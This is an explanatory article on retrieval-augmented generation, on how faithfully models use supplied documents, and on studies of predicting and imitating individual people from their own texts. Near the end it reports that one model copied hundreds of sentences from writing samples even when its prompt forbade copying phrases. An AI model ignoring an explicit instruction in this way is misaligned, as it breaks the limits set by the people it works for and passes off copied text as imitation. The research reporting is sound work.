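# Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Faithfulness to Supplied Source Documents

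## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and what counts as faithful?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's input before the model answers. Developers use it to give a model material that its training did not cover, such as a firm's manuals, this week's news or one person's letters. Without it, the model must rely on the knowledge it learned in training, which technical papers often call "parametric" because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

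The technique matters for questions about people as well as questions of fact. Suppose a town council wants to know how a certain resident would vote on a new road. It could tell a model to answer as a resident of the town (a persona instruction), or it could give the model something the resident wrote. The two inputs can lead to different answers, and when a model has both, one may outweigh the other. To judge the result, we need to know how a text gets into the model and what makes an answer faithful to that text.

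### From a pile of documents to an answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They connected an index of Wikipedia to BART, a text-generating model with 400 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Developers have since replaced most of the parts but kept the basic order of the steps.

A program first splits the documents into chunks. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Retrieval*, gives a default of 800 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), with 400 tokens of overlap between neighbouring chunks. Splitting can separate a sentence from the context needed to understand it. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* gives the example of a line from a financial filing, "The company's revenue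 grew by 3% over the previous quarter." On its own, the line doesn't identify the company or the quarter. Personal writing is at least as vulnerable to this problem, since a letter-writer's "I would agree" may land in one chunk and the "unless" that follows it in the next.

An embedding model then turns every chunk into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model has been trained to give texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. When a user asks a question, the system turns it into a vector as well.

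Next comes the ranking. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which Google Cloud defines in its documentation as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a question vector *q* and a chunk vector *d*:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{|q|\,|d|}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles. In a simplified example with two numbers per vector, *q* is (3, 4) and *d* is (4, 3). The products sum to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. A chunk with the vector (4, −3) would score 0. OpenAI scales its vectors to length 1 in advance, so the sum of products gives the score without any division.

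An example from OpenAI shows the advantage of embedding search over word matching. For the question "When did we go to the moon?", the sentence "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" gets a cosine score of 65%, and one about eating a delicious moon cake gets 28%. Counting shared words reverses the order, with 0% for the landing and 40% for the cake. Word matching is still useful for finding exact strings. Someone who searches a support database for the error code "TS-999" needs the chunk containing that code, and an embedding search may return general text about error codes instead. Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the results, and some then have another model rescore the candidates, which is called reranking. Anthropic combined all of these steps with a short model-written note on where each chunk came from, and the share of relevant documents missing from the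 top 20 chunks fell from 5.7% to 1.9%.

The *k* best chunks go into the prompt beside the question, and the model generates an answer. Lewis and colleagues used 5 or 10 passages in training; Anthropic tried 5, 10 and 20 and did best with 20. The 2020 system handled this last step in a way that few would recognise today. It joined the question to one passage at a time and, in one of its two versions, computed the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* as a weighted sum over the top passages *z*:

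$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k}p(z\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,z)$$

A passage with a better search score therefore counted for more, by a known amount. Current systems generally put all the passages into one prompt, and how the model weights them is much harder to inspect.

On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, Lewis and colleagues' system gave the exact expected answer 44.5% of the time, against 34.5% for T5-11B, a far larger model that relied only on learned knowledge. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, their system still got 11.8% of the questions right. Those answers came from learned knowledge, which matters for faithfulness because a reader could not have told them apart from answers based on the passages.

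### Longer inputs, and models that search for themselves

RAG suited a time when models could take in very little text. OpenAI's input limits have grown from about 4,000 tokens in the early models to 1.05 million for GPT-5.5 (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*). Anthropic estimates that a million tokens is roughly 555,000 words on its current tokenizer. For collections under 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages, it advises developers to skip the search and put everything in the prompt.

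Hamilton and colleagues compared putting all the manuals for three machines in the prompt with using vector search, on 162 expert-checked questions. Two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, answered 73.1% correctly with all the manuals and 65.4% with vector search. Including all the manuals cost 26 times as much per question.

More text does not always help, though. In *CorpusQA* (2026), a test of reasoning over whole collections, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.19 with inputs of 128,000 tokens and 50.73 with a million. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compares retrieved passages with long, randomly sampled stretches of text at matched lengths, and which worked better depended on the model. GPT-4o did better with retrieval, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did better with the long input, and GPT-5 did about equally well with either. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the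 sizes of the gaps probably don't carry over to the strongest systems of December 2026, and rules of thumb such as "always retrieve" shouldn't be carried over either.

The other big change is that models now run the search. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues on a September 2025 research seminar, calls the original fixed sequence of one search followed by one answer "naive RAG". In the newer "active" systems, the model can start further searches while it works. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes the same move towards multi-step search agents as a paradigm shift. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents that hold only file paths or links and load the text when a task calls for it.

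An agent's results depend heavily on the program around the model. Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, tested agents on 116 questions about long chat histories, including facts and preferences users had mentioned about themselves. Using keyword search on the same conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93.1% correctly inside one agent program and 76.7% inside another. Keyword search beat vector search in every pairing of model and program when the results went straight into the prompt, but vector search did better in five of ten pairings when the agent had to open the results from a file. The researchers' own program opened each case with 15 results from vector search, even in the keyword runs, so those runs did not test keyword search alone.

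Letting an agent choose which of someone's personal papers to read adds a new source of error. The agent can report accurately on every letter it opens but miss one in which the writer retracted what the others said.

### One prompt, one sequence

A text ends up in the model's context however it arrives. Suppose a resident sends the council a note about a proposed bypass. If the road is built, the town might lose its allotments, the plots that residents rent to grow vegetables.

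> I would vote for the bypass, but only if the allotments stay. I have not read the traffic study.

A prompt built around the note could look like this:

| Part | Wording | Usual origin |
|---|---|---|
| Persona instruction | You are a typical resident of a small English town. Answer as that resident. | The developer, in the system prompt (the instructions that come before the conversation) |
| Supplied text | Note from a resident: I would vote for the bypass, but only if the allotments stay. I have not read the traffic study. | A search, or a file that the user attaches |
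| Question | Would you vote for the bypass? Rely on the note. | The user |

*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models use retrieved text, describes the model's input in much the same way, as a task instruction, a question and a set of chunks. Although the table is split into rows for human readers, the model receives all three parts as a single sequence of tokens. Developers often separate the parts with headings or tags, as Anthropic recommends, but these are also tokens in that sequence, as is the marker that divides the system prompt from the user's message.

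So the model receives "typical resident" and "only if the allotments stay" in the same sequence, and both affect every word of its answer. Training teaches models to rank instructions by source, but nothing in the sequence enforces that ranking.

Real prompts contain more than this one. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes the user's message as only a small part of what the model receives. The rest comes from the system prompt, files, stored memories and other sources. Anthropic's engineers read transcripts of their own use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and found single requests that contained contradictory instructions about whether to write comments in the code.

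### Faithful, accurate, or like the person

Faithfulness is the degree to which an answer contains only what the supplied text supports and keeps its meaning. An answer is factually accurate if it is true of the world, whatever the supplied text contains. Lewis and colleagues used "factuality" in this second sense when they had people judge whether trusted outside sources could corroborate a statement. Hagen and colleagues list faithfulness and factual correctness as separate qualities, and complain that the common automatic scores capture neither well. An answer about a person can also be judged on resemblance, which is how close it comes to what that person would write or decide.

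Each can hold without the others. Suppose the prompt also contains a council leaflet that misprints the town's traffic as 9,000 vehicles a day, when the true count is 6,000.

- An answer in official prose that gives 9,000 is faithful to the leaflet. It is also false, and nobody would mistake it for the resident's.
- A similar answer that gives 6,000, because the model met the real count in training, is accurate but unfaithful, and it sounds no more like the resident.
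- "I would vote for the bypass. I have read the traffic study and it won me over." This has the resident's short, flat sentences. The note contradicts it, and it is false, since the resident never read the study.

Resemblance can come apart further, because a model may predict someone's vote and write nothing like them, or the reverse.

To measure faithfulness, researchers have to make sure a model can't get the right answer from what it learned in training. Itai and colleagues did this by inventing the companies, products and people in their questions, so that only the supplied documents could contain the answers. No model they tested got more than 90% right overall. The bypass note has the same advantage, because no model has learned about this resident in training. But every model has learned plenty of opinions about bypasses, and these can find their way into its answer.

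### Paraphrase, distortion and overriding

Suppose the council asks a model to report the resident's position. A sound paraphrase would keep the meaning in new words, such as "The resident would vote for the bypass on condition that the allotments remain, and has not read the traffic study."

In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) tested 14 versions of the same retrieved documents, including paraphrases, summaries and lists of facts, on 2,391 questions. The models' accuracy depended mainly on whether a rewritten document still supported the answer. When it did, changes of wording, structure and length had little effect. This suggests that one could check any paraphrase by listing the questions the original could answer and seeing which of them the new version still answers correctly.

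"The resident supports the bypass" fails that check. It correctly answers a bare question about the vote, but it would mislead a council asking whether it may build over the allotments. Omitting the resident's condition is a distortion, a change of meaning in restating a text. Other distortions are easier to miss. "The resident would vote against the bypass if the allotments went" doesn't follow from the note, because the resident only ruled out voting for it and might not vote at all. "The resident knows little about the traffic" turns an admission about one unread study into a general verdict. A quick comparison with the note may not catch these distortions because each starts from something the resident did write.

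Overriding goes further, because the model answers from its learned knowledge, or from an instruction, against what the supplied text supports. With the prompt above, an override might read: "No. Like most people here, I worry about the noise and the price of my house." This replaces the view of the resident who wrote the note with a typical resident's view, or at least the model's idea of one. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the supplied text and learned knowledge give different answers. Itai and colleagues also describe an earlier dataset, RAGTruth, that sorts errors by whether they conflict with the source or add information that has no basis in it. The override here conflicts with the note and also adds worries about noise and house prices, which the note doesn't mention.

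Sometimes the note does not contain the answer. If the council asks whether the resident wants a cycle lane, the faithful reply is that the note does not cover it. Itai and colleagues test this kind of abstention separately from the ability to answer.

We may not be able to tell from a single answer where it came from. If the typical resident also wanted the allotments kept, a model could ignore the note and still paraphrase it perfectly. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) tests for this in an earlier retrieval model called ATLAS by changing a fact in the passage, such as putting in "Milan" where the model had learned a different answer. If the model then answered "Milan", it was copying from the passage, and otherwise it was recalling what it had learned. We can test the resident example the same way, by changing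 the note to "I would vote against the bypass, even if the allotments stay" and checking whether the answer changes.

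## Do a person's own texts predict that person better than a description does?

The resident's note about the bypass contains the answer to one question, so a model only has to report it. Most questions a council might ask have no written answer, such as whether the same resident would pay more tax to keep the library open. For these, the model has to predict the answer from a description of the person or from things the person has said and written.

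Researchers test this by collecting people's real answers, hiding some of them and asking a model to predict the hidden ones. They often call the simulated person a "digital twin". In most of these tests, a person's own material produces better predictions than a description does, but the margin ranges from more than ten percentage points to nothing measurable. The margin seems to depend largely on whether the material is relevant to the question.

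### Two hours of interview against five facts

Park, Zou and colleagues ran the best-known of these tests and posted the paper in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They have since rerun the test on Claude Opus 5.5 and retitled the paper *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*.

An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. It followed a script from the American Voices Project, which outside researchers had designed for their own purposes. The script starts with the person's life story and moves on to neighbourhood, work, health, politics, religion and money. Participants spoke 6,491 words each on average. They then took the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, along with a personality questionnaire and five economic games played for real money. Two weeks later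 they repeated everything except the interview.

The model had to predict each participant's answers to 150 of the survey questions from one of five inputs:

| What the model received | Survey answers it matched |
|---|---|
| Five facts: age, gender, race, party and ideology | 60.4% |
| A short paragraph the participant wrote as a self-description | 59.7% |
| The interview transcript | 69.4% |
| The participant's other survey and questionnaire answers | 69.3% |
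| The interview and the other answers together | 72.8% |

Participants repeated 79.5% of their answers after two weeks, and random guessing would match 35%. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer, which ignores the individual, matches 59.3%. The five facts, which are about what a typical persona instruction contains, added roughly one point to that baseline.

The self-written paragraph did no better, although it is a person's own text. One participant wrote about being 20, living in New York City, liking sports and travel, and loving their family. These details give a model little help in predicting that person's answers about gun laws or confidence in banks.

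### What the 85% means

Later papers usually quote the 2024 result as 85%. This is a normalised figure:

$$\text{normalised accuracy}=\frac{\text{share of a person's answers that the model matches}}{\text{share that the person repeats two weeks later}}$$

If someone repeats 80% of their answers when asked again and the model matches 68% of all their answers, its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 0.85, even though it got almost a third of the answers wrong. The division is reasonable because a model can't be expected to predict answers that the person wouldn't give twice. But it raises every score, including those of crude methods. Always guessing the most common answer has a normalised accuracy of about 0.75 (59.3% divided by 79.5%).

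The figures also differ between versions. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) gives 85% for interviews and about 70% for demographic facts, while *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives 83% and 74%. In the current version, Opus 5.5 scores 88% and 77%, and GPT-4o, the model used in the original test, scores 83% and 71%. Between versions, Park and colleagues dropped 27 survey questions that the interview had also asked in nearly the same words, such as whether the participant was born in the United States. Dropping them probably explains some of the fall from 85% to 83%, because putting them back raises Opus 5.5's raw accuracy with interviews by 2.9 points.

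Opus 5.5, the newer model, did better than GPT-4o with every input, by about four points on average. The interview's lead over the five facts was 9.4 points with GPT-4o and 9.0 with Opus 5.5, so the stronger model did not make up for a thin description.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Part of the gain comes from looking up answers that are already in the transcripts. Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 read 200 of the transcripts and mark, for every survey question, whether the person had stated the answer or given good grounds for inferring it. Participants had stated 10.5% of the answers, and had stated or implied 41.4%. One said "I've been on disability for about 17 years", which makes it very unlikely that they have a supervisor at work. These shares are rough because the model that made the predictions also did the marking.

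The transcripts contained answers, stated or implied, to 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of those about political attitudes and votes. On the questions the transcripts didn't cover at all, predictions from interviews were still 5 points more accurate than predictions from the five facts, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

In the economic games, the model had to predict behavior that the interviews barely covered. In one game, a participant decides how much of $5 to share with a stranger. No participant had told the interviewer how they would play, and the model found grounds for inferring a choice in only 5.5% of cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.28 with the interview and 0.27 with the five facts. Predicting the average choice for everyone also gave an error of 0.28.

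To test whether people's own words mattered, or only the information in them, Park and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn each transcript into bullet points that kept the content and removed the manner of speaking. Accuracy fell from 69.4% to 68.7%, so the bullet points kept 91% of the interview's lead over the five facts. Deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy further, to 67.1%, but the remaining 1,300 or so words still predicted people far better than the paragraph they had written to introduce themselves.

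For this kind of prediction, then, the content of a person's texts matters much more than the wording, though wording may matter a great deal for imitating how someone writes. A model-written digest of a long interview was also a better guide than a short self-portrait, which shows that a text doesn't predict a person better simply because that person wrote it.

A conventional decision-tree program reached 69.8%, about the same as the interview, when it had the person's other survey answers and 200 other participants' answers to the question at hand. A council that can poll 200 residents may therefore not need a two-hour interview with each of the rest. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that builds such simulations. They collected the data before founding it, but the interviews remain private, so outsiders can't rerun the central comparison.

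### Digital twins that hardly improved

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found a much smaller gain from a large amount of personal data. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies, preregistered their measures, and had GPT-4.1 act as each person's twin and answer the same questions. The 164 outcomes included attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a particular article.

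The accuracy score is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, measured as a fraction of the scale's range. For example, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. Random answers score 0.629. The model scored 0.734 with no information about the person, 0.746 with 14 demographic facts, and 0.748 with all 500 or so answers. The difference between the last two scores could be due to chance.

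The full data did somewhat better on correlation, which measures whether the twins of people with high answers also have high answers. It rose from 0.145 with demographic facts to 0.197 with the full data. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen without the answers getting any closer to people's real ones. If two people of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7, a model working from demographics might give both a 3. With the full data, it might give them 3 and 5. Each answer is still one point off, but the two people are now in the right order. That would help a council decide whom to approach first about a petition, but not report what either person thinks.

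The twins' answers were also closer to the model's default answers than to those of the people they represented. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed by an average of 0.175 from the answers the model gave with no information about anyone, and by 0.252 from the people's own answers. They were closest, at 0.132, to the answers the model gave from demographic facts alone. The researchers also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation from any set-up was only 0.232, with GPT-4.1 at its least random setting.

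Scoring partly explains why one team gained nine points and the other almost nothing. An exact match is a stricter test than closeness, which gives a lot of credit for safe answers near the middle of the scale. The model's age is a poor explanation, because GPT-4o is older than GPT-4.1 and got the full benefit of the interviews.

The choice of questions probably explains more. When Park and colleagues calculated correlations across people, as Peng's team did, interviews gave 0.56 for personality traits but only 0.11 for choices in the economic games. That 0.11 was higher than the 0.04 from the five facts, but the interviews didn't reduce the error in the games. Peng and colleagues found the same pattern across their new studies. A survey about religion and work overlaps with what people say in a two-hour interview about their lives, while a reaction to an unfamiliar article may have little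 to do with 500 earlier answers.

The pull towards the default can also be overcome. Given only the five facts, Opus 5.5 agreed with its default answers (those it gave with no information about the person) 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. Given the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the default 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

Better predictions of individuals don't guarantee better predictions of groups. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) compares the differences between political parties in simulated answers with those in reference answers. The model Qwen3.8 deviated from the reference by 23.77 when given only each person's party and by 29.23 when given a persona summary. The earlier Qwen3.5 deviated by 21.70 and 23.86. In Park's test, by contrast, the interview and survey answers together halved the average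 error in the sample's mean answers. Anyone simulating a town rather than a single resident would have to check the group figures separately.

### People the model already knows

All of these tests use fixed-choice questions, which *Identity from the Outside* describes as a narrow measure of resemblance to a person. In *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) compared a model's free-form answers with what people had actually said. They collected more than 23,000 interviews with 1,000 public figures, an average of 11.5 hours per person, and split them into questions and answers. The model could draw on the oldest 80% of each person's interviews and was tested on the most recent 20%.

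The main comparison covers 100 of these people and 30,355 test questions, with GPT-4.1 writing the answers. The simplest prompt contained only an instruction to speak as the named person. Other prompts added a Wikipedia profile, the person's answers to the 100 most similar earlier questions, or 100 to 1,000 of the person's earlier answers in date order.

Three other models then rated from 1 to 5 how closely each answer matched the content of the real one, and checked whether it contradicted known facts about the person. They also inferred a rough personality profile from the generated answers and compared it with one inferred from the real answers. A separate multiple-choice test of facts from the interviews needed no judge. Where the table has three figures, they come from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in that order.

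| Material in the prompt | Multiple choice (%) | Content match (1–5) | Personality match (%) | Answers with contradictions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 85.9 | 3.27 / 2.21 / 2.60 | 71.0 / 71.8 / 79.4 | 7.10 / 19.88 / 16.27 |
| Wikipedia profile | 86.0 | 3.31 / 2.17 / 2.62 | 68.0 / 74.0 / 79.6 | 6.27 / 20.14 / 16.15 |
| 100 retrieved answers | 87.7 | 3.52 / 2.61 / 2.94 | 78.4 / 75.6 / 84.0 | 6.27 / 14.85 / 12.57 |
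| 100 answers in date order | 87.3 | 3.24 / 2.50 / 2.80 | 74.8 / 72.8 / 82.4 | 6.10 / 16.23 / 13.76 |
| 1,000 answers in date order | 89.3 | 3.34 / 2.62 / 2.86 | 75.6 / 70.2 / 69.8 | 5.72 / 12.44 / 10.43 |

Retrieved answers beat the name alone on every measure and with every judge, but the gains were modest. Content rose by 0.25 to 0.40 on a five-point scale, and multiple-choice accuracy by less than two points. When two annotators compared pairs of answers, they agreed with the automatic judge only 45.6% of the time if its scores were one point apart, and 74.5% if two points apart. Errors in single scores can cancel out over 30,355 questions, and the agreement between three judges is reassuring. But someone reading two answers side by side might well not notice the improvement.

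The margins are small mainly because GPT-4.1 had already learned about these people in training. The first row shows that it got 85.9% of the multiple-choice questions right with nothing but a name. That would also explain why the Wikipedia profile added almost nothing. A longer extract from the same articles didn't help much either. No model has learned about the resident who wrote to the council, so for private individuals these figures probably understate how much their own texts would add.

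The larger run, on all 1,000 people, supports this reading. Contradictions rose by 27% to 40%, depending on the method. Li and colleagues attribute this to thinner interview material, since the other 900 people averaged 437 earlier answers and the first 100 averaged 1,375. But the rate also rose for the name-only prompt, which uses no interviews. The model probably knew less about the people with fewer interviews to begin with.

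#### Choosing the right answers to supply

Li and colleagues also tried 100 answers chosen at random, to check whether the improvement came simply from giving the model more to read. GPT-4o's score for content match rose from 3.27 to 3.38 with the random answers, and to 3.52 with the retrieved ones. A little under half the gain therefore came from having some of the person's answers, and the rest came from having relevant ones. Ten well-chosen answers scored 3.46, higher than 100 random ones.

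Selecting answers by relevance was not best for every purpose. Going from 100 retrieved answers to 1,000 in date order reduced contradictions with all three judges, most clearly with Claude, from 14.85% to 12.44%. A longer record gives the model more chances to find details such as the right birthplace or the name of the first band. But the personality match got worse. With Gemini as judge, it fell from 84.0% to 69.8%, well below the score from the name alone. It also ended up below the name-alone score with Claude as judge, and fell less with GPT-4o. The size of the fall is uncertain because the personality profiles are crude (each of five traits is low, neutral or high), but supplying everything a person has ever said won't necessarily make the result resemble them more.

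#### Training on the texts instead

A developer could also train a model on someone's interviews instead of putting them in the prompt. Li and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, training a separate version for each of the 100 people. Compared with putting 100 answers in the prompt, training made the model sound more like its subject, raising the personality match from 74.8% to 77.8%, and increased multiple-choice accuracy from 75.4% to 79.0%. But the trained versions got more facts wrong in free answers, where the content match fell from 2.73 to 2.44 and contradictions rose from 13.8% to 16.6%. A single version trained on all 1,000 people did worse still, with contradictions in 18.2% of answers.

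Training worked better when the person's texts stayed in the prompt. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the target questions, then gave it a new person's interview and survey answers to read. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than Opus 5.5's. The same training with only the five demographic facts reached 62.2%. The training seems to have taught the model how to use a person's material, and it helped little without that material. It also requires other people's answers to the target questions, which most developers won't have.

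### A profile summary or the originals?

Many systems have a model write a profile summary once and put it in every prompt in place of the user's own texts. This is cheaper, and the summary is easier for the user to inspect. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression*, compared the two approaches on a single fixed model with about 7 billion parameters, so that only the supplied text differed.

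The researchers used two tasks from LaMP, a standard set of personalisation tests, with 200 users for each. In LaMP-2, the model files a news article under one of 15 categories, as the user would. In LaMP-3, it predicts the user's rating, from 1 to 5, from their product review. A typical user had about 188 past items with known categories or ratings. The researchers' method, PersonaLink, condensed these into a summary of about 250 tokens containing a description of the user's preferences, a few examples and some rules of thumb. It then tested the summary on items it had held back and rewrote it to fix the mistakes. Rewriting did not reliably improve the summary after the first version.

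| Supplied text | Correct categories (higher is better) | Average rating error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.645 | 0.500 |
| Another user's profile | 0.665 | 0.565 |
| Profile summary | 0.745 | 0.455 |
| 3 retrieved items | 0.760 | 0.290 |
| 5 retrieved items | 0.765 | 0.285 |
| 20 retrieved items | 0.790 | 0.250 |
| The user's whole history | 0.715 | 0.280 |

The second row is a control that uses another user's profile, to test whether any extra text about a reader or reviewer would help. The wrong profile hardly improved the choice of category, and it made the predicted ratings less accurate than they were with no profile. The benefit of the summary therefore comes from having the right person's history.

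Yoon and colleagues call summary and retrieval tied on categories. The scores of 0.745 and 0.760 differ by three users out of 200, far too few to separate the methods, though a test of this size could also miss a real difference of several points. On macro-F1, which gives rare and common categories equal weight, the summary scored 0.514 and three retrieved items scored 0.607. Even one retrieved item did slightly better than the summary. The summary seems to have captured users' main habits but left out some of the unusual ones.

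A user's past reviews predicted their ratings better than a summary did. The summary reduced the average error from 0.500 to 0.455, while five past reviews reduced it to 0.285. Three old reviews with their ratings can often show whether a person would give three stars or four to a product that "works fine, but the lid is loose." That is hard to convey in a summary, even one that describes the person as a generous reviewer who dislikes flimsy products. When the researchers removed parts of the summary one at a time, removing the rules hurt category predictions most, and removing the examples hurt rating predictions most. The little information the summary contained about how a user rates products came mostly from its excerpts of the original text.

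Not every summary loses this much. Park's bullet points kept nearly all of the interview's value. Peng and colleagues cut their personal data from about 128,000 characters to 13,000 and got very similar results, although accuracy was low to begin with. But *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) notes that a persona summary did worse than the full transcript on Twin-2K-500's test questions, and describes the evidence on compression as mixed.

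The summaries that performed well were long and detailed. Park's listed people's answers to the interviewer's main questions, and Peng's gave test scores with the person's rank in the population. PersonaLink's summaries, at 250 tokens, had room for little more than a characterisation. But length alone isn't enough, since the whole history, at about 18,800 tokens, produced fewer correct categories than three well-chosen items did.

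Whoever writes a summary also has to anticipate the questions. A summary of the resident's letters might read "supports road improvements, values green space", which is true and adequate for most purposes but omits the condition about the allotments that decides the vote. Retrieval happens after the council asks about the bypass, so it can find the sentence containing that condition. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) applies the same idea to survey data. Its program reads the new question, identifies what an answer might depend on, and searches the person's earlier answers for evidence. No method that read the full transcript did detectably better.

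Adding a description to a person's own texts can make predictions worse. When Yoon and colleagues added a profile summary to retrieved reviews, the rating error was 0.335, compared with 0.285 to 0.290 for three or five retrieved reviews alone. The summary apparently made the model rely less on the reviews, which were better evidence. For categories, adding the summary did no harm, with 0.765 correct.

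## Do writing samples make a model write like their author?

Park's bullet points predicted people's answers almost as well as their own words did, but they would be little help with a letter in someone's own voice. Asked to write to the council for the resident with the allotments, a model might produce this:

> While I broadly welcome the proposed bypass, my support remains contingent on the preservation of our much-loved allotments.

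The position is right, but the resident writes short, flat sentences and would probably have stopped at "only if the allotments stay".

A model given a few samples of someone's writing writes slightly more like that person. In most tests, though, its output still resembles a model's writing more than the person's. The main exceptions are a model that copied whole sentences from its samples and models that researchers trained on an author's complete works.

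### How software judges an imitation

Forensic linguists use authorship tests to tell whether a person wrote a message or somebody else imitated them, and researchers now use the same tests on models' writing. An authorship verification program decides whether the same person wrote two texts. An authorship attribution program picks the most likely author from a list.

Many of these programs use style embeddings. As in search, a model turns each text into a vector, but this model is trained to give texts by the same author similar vectors. LUAR, a common choice, was trained on millions of Reddit posts.

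Gupta and Ishihara (2026) set a pass mark for imitations in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* by measuring the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between reviews by 2,144 Amazon customers. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. A threshold of 0.2648 separated the two kinds of pair best, so an imitation passes if it is closer than that to the author's real reviews. If we draw one pair of each kind at random, the same-author pair is closer 96% of the time, but some people's genuine reviews would still fail the test.

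Researchers also have to keep the author's own words out of the task description. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) had a model write blog posts without telling it anything about the blogger. When the prompt contained the opening of a real post, a second model judged in 50% of cases that the same person could have written both texts. When the prompt contained a neutral summary of the post instead, the figure fell to 22%.

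### Five samples and a summary

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of these tests, with 400 ordinary writers and six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick). They held back some of each person's texts and had GPT-4.1 summarise them. A model then received one summary and five other randomly chosen texts by the same person, and had to write the missing text in that person's style. For comparison, four of the models also worked from the summary alone.

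The table gives the share of imitations that verification programs attributed to the real author, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

| Genre | Summary only | Summary and five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Emails | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Reddit posts | 49–57% | 50–66% |
| Blog posts | 8–10% | 17–21% |

The news result is less impressive than it looks, because the models scored 93% or more without any samples of the journalist's writing. The journalists in this collection covered different subjects, so a summary of an article was often enough to identify its author. News articles and emails also follow conventions that a model already knows. Bloggers and Reddit users have more freedom, including in how they use asterisks and exclamation marks, so the models had more to learn from their samples.

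How hard blogs are to imitate depends partly on the test, however. When an attribution program picked five candidates out of 100, they included the right blogger for 38% to 44% of imitations, but the right Reddit user for only 26% to 36%. Wang and colleagues also compared countable features, such as types of word and patterns of syntax. In a smaller follow-up, blog imitations did best on this measure and were closer to the right author than to others 83% of the time. The models apparently matched many of the bloggers' countable habits but missed whatever else the verification programs relied on.

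Increasing the number of samples from two to ten barely changed the models' scores, and *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that imitation peaked at five excerpts in a test that went up to 20.

Choosing samples on the same topic, as a retrieval system would, lowered the verification scores from 95% to 81% for emails and from 19% to 10% for blogs. Li and colleagues found the opposite for the content of people's answers, where relevant material helped most. Wang and colleagues suspect that texts on one topic show too little of a writer's range. A developer who wants both the right opinion and the right voice may need to select two sets of texts, one by topic and one for variety.

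### Newer models, and one that copied

Gupta and Ishihara tested six models from late 2025 on product reviews. They picked the 100 Amazon customers with the most consistent style, which should make imitation easier. They gave each model three reviews by one customer at a time, about 2,100 words in total, and had it review a product from a category the samples didn't cover. They used a short prompt with only an instruction to learn the style, and a longer one with instructions to pay attention to sentence rhythm, vocabulary and tone and not to copy phrases. Each model wrote 400 reviews.

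Gemini 3 Pro passed the distance test 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed. GPT-5.2's reviews were an average distance of 0.449 from the originals, which is more than the usual distance between reviews by two different customers.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With the short prompt, its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples, compared with 58 when the customers' own reviews were matched against one another. The longer prompt, which forbade copying, only reduced Gemini's count to 690. One customer had written "before I had bought the Proctor-Silex", and Gemini kept the sentence but changed the ending to "the off-brand torture device".

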